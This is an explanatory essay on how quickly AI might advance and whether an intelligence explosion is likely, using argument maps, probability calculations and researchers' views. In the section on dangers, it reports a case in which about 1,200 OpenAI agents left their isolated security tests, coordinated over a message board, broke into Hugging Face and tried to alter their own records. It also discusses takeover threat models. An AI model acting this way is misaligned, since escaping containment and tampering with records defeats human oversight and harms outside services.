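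Investment reflects what firms expect from AI. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if a boom would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. This suggests that the firms expect a large boom in that sector, though not necessarily across the whole economy, and they could be wrong.

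Economists and people in the AI industry have looked at the same evidence for years without coming much closer to agreement. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that they may differ more in the beliefs they started with than in their views on AI.

### How long adoption takes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a slow transformation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use those products well. The last stage can take decades because organisations, laws and habits have to change. For example, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them.

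Early figures on AI fit this pattern. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that generative AI was used in only 5.7% of US working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024, and that only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day. Most used it for separate tasks, such as help with writing. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures are better evidence of how slowly people adopted a helpful tool than of how they would respond to a replacement for a whole team.

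That difference is the best reply to the comparison with electricity. Despite the negative tests, Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft's crew, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the limit. A new company staffed entirely by AI would have no employees to retrain and no old habits to change. It would still need customers, permits and buildings, and some customers would insist on dealing with a person.

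Physical work takes time. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight years to test and approve. If AI made the design instantaneous, the drug would still take eight years. But researchers could test many more drugs at once, so after eight years far more might arrive each year. Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation could keep even superhuman AI from speeding up technology much. These delays limit the effects of an intelligence explosion but don't make one less likely.

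AI might therefore become far more capable than its effect on the economy would suggest. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expected world output to double over four years before it ever doubled in one, which would give some warning. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky doubted this partly because regulation makes new technology hard to deploy, so AI could become extremely capable while output grew at its usual pace.

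The same essay shows how steady progress could have sudden effects. In its example, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The increase from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, but the increase from 66 to 200 transforms society.

### One project or many

How the gains would be shared matters as much as their size. Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts in 2008 and again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, which planned a new panel on the question for October 2026, according to Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*.

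Yudkowsky thought that a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. An AI that improves itself can keep its gains to itself, and other projects may be unable to use improvements designed for a different system. Similarly, humans didn't share the benefits of their larger brains with chimpanzees. Hanson replied that intelligence consists of many separate skills and tools, and that no single insight provides them all. Companies buy, sell and copy these skills and tools, so a project that tried to develop everything alone would fall behind the wider economy.

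Whether automating AI research would give one company a large lead depends partly on how much its rivals can copy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that capability doubles every year and one company is three months ahead of another, which makes it about 19% more capable. If the leader fully automates its research and progress becomes ten times as fast, it makes 30 months of progress in the three months before its rival does the same. It is then 5.7 times as capable as the rival, though still only three months ahead. If the rival can copy most of the leader's methods during those months, the gap may hardly grow.

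Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires progress to speed up faster than methods spread. Several companies now compete at the frontier, as Hanson would predict. But none has fully automated its research, so nobody has yet observed the situation in the example.

Gains that are spread widely can still arrive quickly. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes a sudden jump from fast but continuous progress, two possibilities that people often confuse. Christiano, who long argued for continuous progress, predicted in November 2026 that progress would soon be very rapid and that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano also called for a pause.

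### Which dangers need an explosion

Smith observes that nearly every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an intelligence explosion. His November 2026 essay argues that the debate should focus on a different event.

There is a good case for that view, because several dangers depend on what AI can do, however quickly it learned to do it. A system that helps a terrorist design a virus is just as dangerous if steady progress produced it. AI systems can also escape human control without an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on security tests in isolation. According to their account, the agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to alter their own records.

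Other arguments about catastrophe do need a fast and concentrated rise, because one company, government or AI system could seize power before anyone responded only if it quickly pulled far ahead of all the others. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. They add that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this. Spreading the gains widely would reduce these dangers but increase the danger from the virus, because more people would have access to the system that can design it.

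The main answer to Smith is that faster progress leaves people less time to respond. Suppose a dangerous ability is five years away at the present pace, and building defences against it takes three years. The defences will be ready two years early. If AI progress becomes ten times as fast but the defences still take three years, the ability will arrive in six months and the defences will be two and a half years late.

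AI could speed up defences too, but not equally in every field. In computer security, Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence could move at the same speed, since both are largely digital. With disease, AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer the vaccine. The slow factories, supply chains and approvals that sceptics cite as limits on economic growth would also delay the vaccine.

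## How argument maps locate the disagreement

When one fact, such as the slowness of factories, supports some claims and counts against others, readers can easily lose track of what an objection would refute if it were correct. An argument map is a diagram that helps with this by putting each claim in its own box and using lines to show which claims support or attack which others.

### Support and attack

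Some premises support a conclusion only together. Chalmers claims that AI+ will exist and that, if it does, AI++ will follow. Together, these claims imply that AI++ will exist. Mapmakers link such premises by joining their lines into one arrow to the conclusion. Other reasons support a claim separately. Chalmers argues for the equivalence premise from brain emulation and from evolution, and someone who rejects the argument from evolution can still accept the premise because of the argument from brain emulation. Mapmakers give each of these arguments its own arrow.

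The distinction matters because a critic can defeat a linked argument by refuting one premise, but has to answer separate reasons one by one.

Attacks also come in two kinds, rebuttal and undercut, according to TU Dresden's lecture *Argumentation*. A rebuttal is a reason to think a claim is false, while an undercut is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, which might still be true.

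An objection can either rebut or undercut METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A new measurement that found no acceleration would rebut it. Salvaggio's objections undercut it. Besides the redactions, they include Anthropic's motive for wanting a high figure, since it was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. If these objections are sound, the report is weaker evidence, but the models may still have been improving twice as fast.

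Software that uses the Argument Interchange Format, a standard for storing argument maps, gives every inference its own node so that an undercut, an objection to the inference itself, can be attached to it. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* uses such a node for an objection by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon to the argument that superintelligence threatens human survival. They argue that one premise is about general intelligence and another is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve given goals, so both premises could be true without the conclusion following.

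### Four maps of the argument

Maps of this debate differ in which parts they show in detail. *The Singularity - Overview and Framework* (Danaher, 2012) divides the debate into three theses. The Explosion thesis is that each AI will create a more intelligent one, up to some limit of intelligence or resources. The Unfriendliness thesis is that AI+ or AI++ will very probably have goals opposed to ours, or act against our goals. The Inevitability thesis is that people can't avoid creating an unfriendly AI+.

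Each thesis is a point on a scale. The views below the Explosion thesis are that AI+ will exist but won't set off an explosion, that AI will reach only the human level, and that it won't get even that far. Danaher notes that many of the dangers of an explosion would also follow from AI+ alone, though they might be less severe. On inevitability, someone might think that people can't avoid creating an unfriendly AI+ but can keep it contained, or that they can steer research towards a friendly one. The scales help show partial agreement, which a simple choice between accepting and rejecting the singularity would hide.

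A 2017 seminar map of the central argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has only a few boxes on whether superintelligence will arrive. Two of the premises are that several technological paths lead to it and that intelligent systems can help to improve their own abilities. Together they support the claim that superintelligence this century is a serious possibility. Most of the other boxes concern danger, control and whether to slow development. One argument for slowing down is that development creates a risk of human extinction, while one against is that society won't prepare seriously until development is under way, so an early start allows more time. The map is of little use for finding out why two people disagree about an intelligence explosion, because the dispute about diminishing returns and bottlenecks would all fall under the single box on self-improvement.

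*Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* belongs to a collection that also includes a map of Chalmers's argument. The map starts with the main argument and then adds the support for each premise: two arguments for equivalence and one each for extension and amplification. The layout shows that refuting just one argument would leave the amplification premise without support.

Another page in the collection, *The singularity claim*, uses passages from Good and Vinge as the basis for claiming that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. These are two claims, and Chalmers's argument supports only the first, because he leaves the question of control aside. Giving each its own box would prevent a good objection to one from looking like an objection to both.

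The most ambitious map is a computer model, described in *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). Its team built on an earlier diagram of cruxes by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, reviewed the literature, consulted experts and wrote software that can use probability estimates. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* covers the part of the model about how quickly AI would advance once it reached a high level. In that part, analogies and general beliefs about intelligence feed into two modules, one on an intelligence explosion and the other on a sudden jump without self-improvement. Both affect the model's answers about how fast AI advances and whether the most capable AI ends up in one system or many.

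The map separates questions that people often combine. Someone could reject an intelligence explosion and still expect a sudden jump, perhaps because of a new training method. Yudkowsky and Hanson's dispute over whether one project would pull far ahead comes after the question of speed on the map, so people who disagree about projects may actually disagree about speed.

### Which arguments can stand together

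Drawing a map doesn't settle which side is right. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to work out which arguments on a map someone can accept together. It ignores the content of the arguments and considers only which ones attack which. Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, explains the method and its later variants. The basic definitions are:

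- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks itself or another member.
- A set defends an argument if it contains an attack on everything that attacks the argument.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred extension is an admissible set that isn't part of a larger admissible set.

A simplified version of the example in *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* starts with the amplification premise, which nothing attacks yet. A critic then objects that improving AI brings diminishing returns. A defender attacks this objection with the proportionality thesis. The critic attacks the thesis with Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's complexity brake, the idea that progress gets harder as scientists learn more.

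| Latest addition | Preferred extensions | Amplification premise |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification premise | {amplification} | Accepted |
| Diminishing returns attack amplification | {diminishing returns} | Rejected |
| Proportionality attacks diminishing returns | {proportionality, amplification} | Accepted |
| The complexity brake attacks proportionality | {complexity brake, diminishing returns} | Rejected |
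| Proportionality also attacks the complexity brake | {proportionality, amplification} and {complexity brake, diminishing returns} | Undecided |

The last row represents a reply Chalmers might make, that the complexity brake is itself an argument from diminishing returns, which the proportionality thesis defeats. The thesis and the brake then attack each other, and each side has an admissible set. The thesis defends itself and the amplification premise, while the brake defends itself and diminishing returns.

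A cautious reasoner accepts only arguments that belong to every preferred extension, and none of the four does. A more permissive reasoner accepts any argument that belongs to at least one, and all four qualify, though no single extension contains all four.

The verdicts depend on whether the map draws attacks as one-way or mutual. In the table, diminishing returns attack the amplification premise, but the premise doesn't attack back. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* starts with the two sides attacking each other, so it finds two extensions before Chalmers replies. If the attacks stayed mutual, adding the complexity brake would leave the premise undecided, because the premise could still defend itself. The commentary instead reports that the premise is rejected at that stage. This would follow if the premise had no defence of its own once its main support, the proportionality thesis,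 was defeated.

The method also ignores how strong each argument is. The full map includes objections that AI+ systems might not want to build successors, that people might stop them, and that resources might run out. Chalmers has to answer every one. A foolish objection that nobody had answered would defeat the premise just as a good one would, and the verdict would change as soon as someone added a reply.

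The map is useful because it shows where the arguments deadlock. According to the commentary, breaking the deadlock requires going deeper into the opposing arguments. Each side could be partly right, since better AI systems might be better researchers while the remaining improvements became harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, compare the strength of these two effects. The attacks between proportionality and the complexity brake therefore represent a disagreement about the value of r, which researchers have to estimate because further work on the diagram would not supply it.

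### Adding probabilities

An argument map can show weak and strong arguments in the same way, so some mapmakers attach probabilities to the claims. As an invented example, suppose someone gives the equivalence premise a probability of 0.9, the extension premise 0.8 if equivalence is true, and the amplification premise 0.5 if both others are true. The probability that all three are true is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36.

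| Change to the estimates | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| Equivalence becomes certain | 0.40 |
| Extension becomes certain | 0.45 |
| Amplification falls to 0.3 | 0.22 |
| Amplification rises to 0.7 | 0.50 |

Proving the equivalence premise beyond doubt would add only 0.04 to the result, while moving the amplification premise from 0.3 to 0.7 would add 0.28. Two people with these estimates should therefore spend their time on amplification, even if they find equivalence more interesting. Disproving equivalence would reduce the result to zero, but someone who gives that premise a probability of 0.9 doesn't expect this to happen.

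In 2012 Danaher gave AI+ a probability of about 0.75 but felt unable to estimate the chance of an explosion, which depends on whether some abilities amplify themselves and whether limits prevent it. He also thought that a 10% chance of an explosion would be enough to deserve attention. Given his figure for AI+, the overall chance would reach 10% if the chance of an explosion after AI+ were only about 13%.

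Chalmers's conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters, so a forecast must also be multiplied by the probability that nothing stops the process. If that probability is 0.7, the result falls from 0.36 to about 0.25.

### How the multiplication goes wrong

Estimating each premise separately and multiplying the results gives the wrong probability if the premises are not independent. Suppose good ideas for improving AI are either plentiful or scarce, with equal probability. If they are plentiful, the extension and amplification premises each have a 0.9 chance of being true. If they are scarce, each has a 0.1 chance. Each premise therefore has an overall probability of 0.5, and multiplying the two as if they were independent gives 0.25.

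If the extension premise is true, good ideas are probably plentiful, and the chance that the amplification premise is also true rises to 0.82. The chance that both are true is therefore 0.5 × 0.82, or 0.41. With a third premise of the same kind, the chance that all three are true would be 0.365, almost three times the 0.125 given by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5.

This mistake gets worse as the map gets more detailed. Ten premises at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35, so a critic can make almost any forecast look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. The mistake can also make a forecast too high, for example if governments are more likely to ban automated research after they have seen AI+ but the forecast uses today's lower chance of a ban.

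A map can also leave out a route to the conclusion. The 0.36 is the chance that one chain of premises holds, but superintelligence might arrive in another way. If there is a 20% chance of this when the chain fails, the total is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.2, or about 0.49. Davidson and colleagues put the odds of continued acceleration after full automation at 50% from software alone, but 90% once chip design and chip production could contribute. A map that included only software would leave out much of the case for an explosion, and refuting everything on it would not refute the other routes.

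### Patel, his critics and Erdil

In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel published an argument for superintelligence by 2030 and then answered objections to it. The current form of the argument has three linked premises:

- Automation: AI systems will soon be able to do AI research as well as the best people.
- Acceleration: automated research will make AI progress much faster for long enough to matter.
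- Breadth: this progress will produce systems that surpass people at nearly everything.

As Williams notes, claims like these combine a direction with a speed and scale. Someone can therefore agree that AI is heading towards automated research but deny that it will get there soon. An argument map needs separate boxes for the general claim and its date.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI development to be automated within a couple of years, possibly within months. The main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where computers can also check many of the results. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

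Ord warns that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. This undercuts the analogy between mathematics and AI research, because the ability to prove given theorems may be a poor guide to the ability to do research. Patel replies that AI companies care less about theory than mathematicians do and want any method that makes training cheaper or models better, so trying huge numbers of ideas would be more useful in AI than in mathematics.

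The transformer, introduced in 2017, relies on attention, which researchers had already identified as a way to pass information across long sequences. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a persistent system that combined known ideas might have found it. But the right combination is much easier to see in hindsight, and an AI system in 2015 would have had to test many combinations that failed.

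Cindy Wu disputed the claim that AI research is easy to check. She argued that someone first has to turn a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat on, and that this is most of the work of creating general AI. In the follow-up discussion, Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text left out of its training data, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematics problems it solves.

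Wu also objected that improvement depends on data, which someone has to create. Patel replied with a study, done with Princeton student Jerry Han, that compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the main phase of training than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from improved filtering and from artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other subjects.

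This is a good answer for the main phase of training. It is less convincing for research judgement, where nobody has an equally clear measure. Patel's video-game test also shows Wu's difficulty, because a laboratory that trained its models on hundreds of games to raise the score might only make them better at games, and no better at learning anything else.

Another critic, Jim, wrote that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. Jim's experience is weak evidence against the automation premise because that premise is about one unusual kind of work. It is more relevant to breadth, since it suggests that large gains at coding and mathematics haven't yet carried over to some other jobs.

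Patel defends the claim of breadth by pointing to earlier advances in AI methods. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also worked for general text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and the models then became useful in many other fields. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

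Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts part of the automation premise but rejects this conclusion. He expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. This would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect it to make the models dramatically different in nature.

Patel's examples are good evidence that better AI methods improve many abilities at once. But Patel also says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem and still can't work as a video editor. If all the progress since GPT-3 left gaps like this, the same amount of further progress might leave some too. A defender of breadth has to explain why the next advance would close these gaps, for example by giving AI systems a much better way to learn from experience.

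Patel offers three pieces of evidence for acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled, Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development, and the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day to over $7,000 within a summer. The OpenAI figure measures how much researchers used AI, not how much faster they progressed. The other two concern Anthropic, so they aren't fully independent. None of the three directly tests what would happen after full automation.

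In a debate hosted by Patel, Ege Erdil said he and Daniel Kokotajlo differed mainly in how far each believed in a "software-only singularity", another name for a software-driven intelligence explosion. As Erdil described it, the feedback continues for many orders of magnitude and might produce ten years of progress in six months. He gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and put Kokotajlo's figure above 50%.

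Two people can find out which premise accounts for a gap like this by swapping their estimates one at a time. The numbers in the next table are invented, but they produce results in the same ranges.

| Whose estimates | Automation within three years | Explosion if automated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Sceptic | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Sceptic, with the optimist's view of automation | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
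| Sceptic, with the optimist's view of what follows | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |

Agreement about automation would hardly change this sceptic's conclusion, but agreement about what happens after it would close most of the gap. The dispute is therefore mainly about the second estimate, and news that AI had automated another research task would do little to resolve it.

Erdil said the same issue separates him from Paul Christiano. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, within a year, there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government if nobody slows development. This figure isn't directly comparable with Erdil's, because it covers one year instead of three and describes a different event.

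A disagreement can be a crux for one conclusion but not for another. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that society needs a serious plan at either figure. The size of the risk is therefore not a crux for whether to prepare. But Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development, and a higher estimate of the risk might affect that view.

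They also disagreed about how future AI systems would treat people, and whether the apparent niceness of current systems is good evidence of that. On Danaher's map, that question belongs to the Unfriendliness thesis. Settling it would change how dangerous an intelligence explosion seemed, but not how likely.

Their predictions for 2027 offer a partial test. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not that year and expects progress to accelerate afterwards. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If laboratories automate their research but progress doesn't accelerate, Erdil will have been right about the main crux. If they don't automate it, Kokotajlo's timing will have been wrong, but the crux will remain untested.

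### Where AI researchers divide

Podcast guests are a small and unusual group. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked a wider range of people about the same premises. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from other firms or non-profits.

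The participants broadly agreed about the direction of AI development. Seventeen described AI first helping with programming and gradually becoming able to do research by itself. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only one or two rejected recursive self-improvement outright, depending on which count in the paper is correct.

The 25 participants disagreed about the path to automation. Most researchers at leading companies thought that steady improvements would lead there. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficult part was telling good ideas from bad ones, which is close to Wu's objection about measures.

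These disagreements concern automation, but Erdil and Kokotajlo's main crux is what automation would lead to, which the interviews also covered. In sixteen transcripts, participants expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints. Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven transcripts, and data in five. Only nine participants were academics, so at least seven of the doubters worked elsewhere. The split between companies and universities is therefore clearer for automation than for acceleration.

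Some of the agreement may come from the definitions the interviewers gave. They described AI systems for automating research as able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. A system could do this while people still did most of the work, so someone who expected such systems might not expect full automation. They defined an intelligence explosion as a process in which each AI builds a better one faster than the last time, resulting in exponential growth. But the percentage rate of exponential growth doesn't rise, so two participants who accepted this definition could have had quite different growth curves in mind.

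The sample also can't show how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 took part. They found ten of these through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations, and the other 15 through relevant papers and workshops. One author developed the categories alone, and the AI model Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. Field and colleagues didn't measure whether a second person would categorise the interviews the same way, and they make no claim about a consensus in the field.

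Participants offered explanations for each other's views. Some said that universities reward criticism, and one feared that academics who discussed an intelligence explosion would look like crackpots. Others pointed out that believers tend to join AI companies and that these companies have to impress investors. A researcher who used to work at a leading company said that people at such companies had seen earlier objections to AI progress fail. The explanations about incentives are undercuts, which means they give reasons to put less weight on what a group believes without addressing its arguments about computing power or research ideas.

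Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change people's minds, which is a direct way to find a crux. One PhD student doubted that language models could have paradigm-shifting ideas, but expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within a year or two. The student could therefore accept much of the case for faster progress.

Models getting better at evaluating research ideas, including in areas they hadn't trained on, would "maybe" persuade a researcher at a large technology company that an intelligence explosion was getting closer. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems were sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would work. These studies meet part of this test, and would meet more of it if the same systems also did well in fields new to them.
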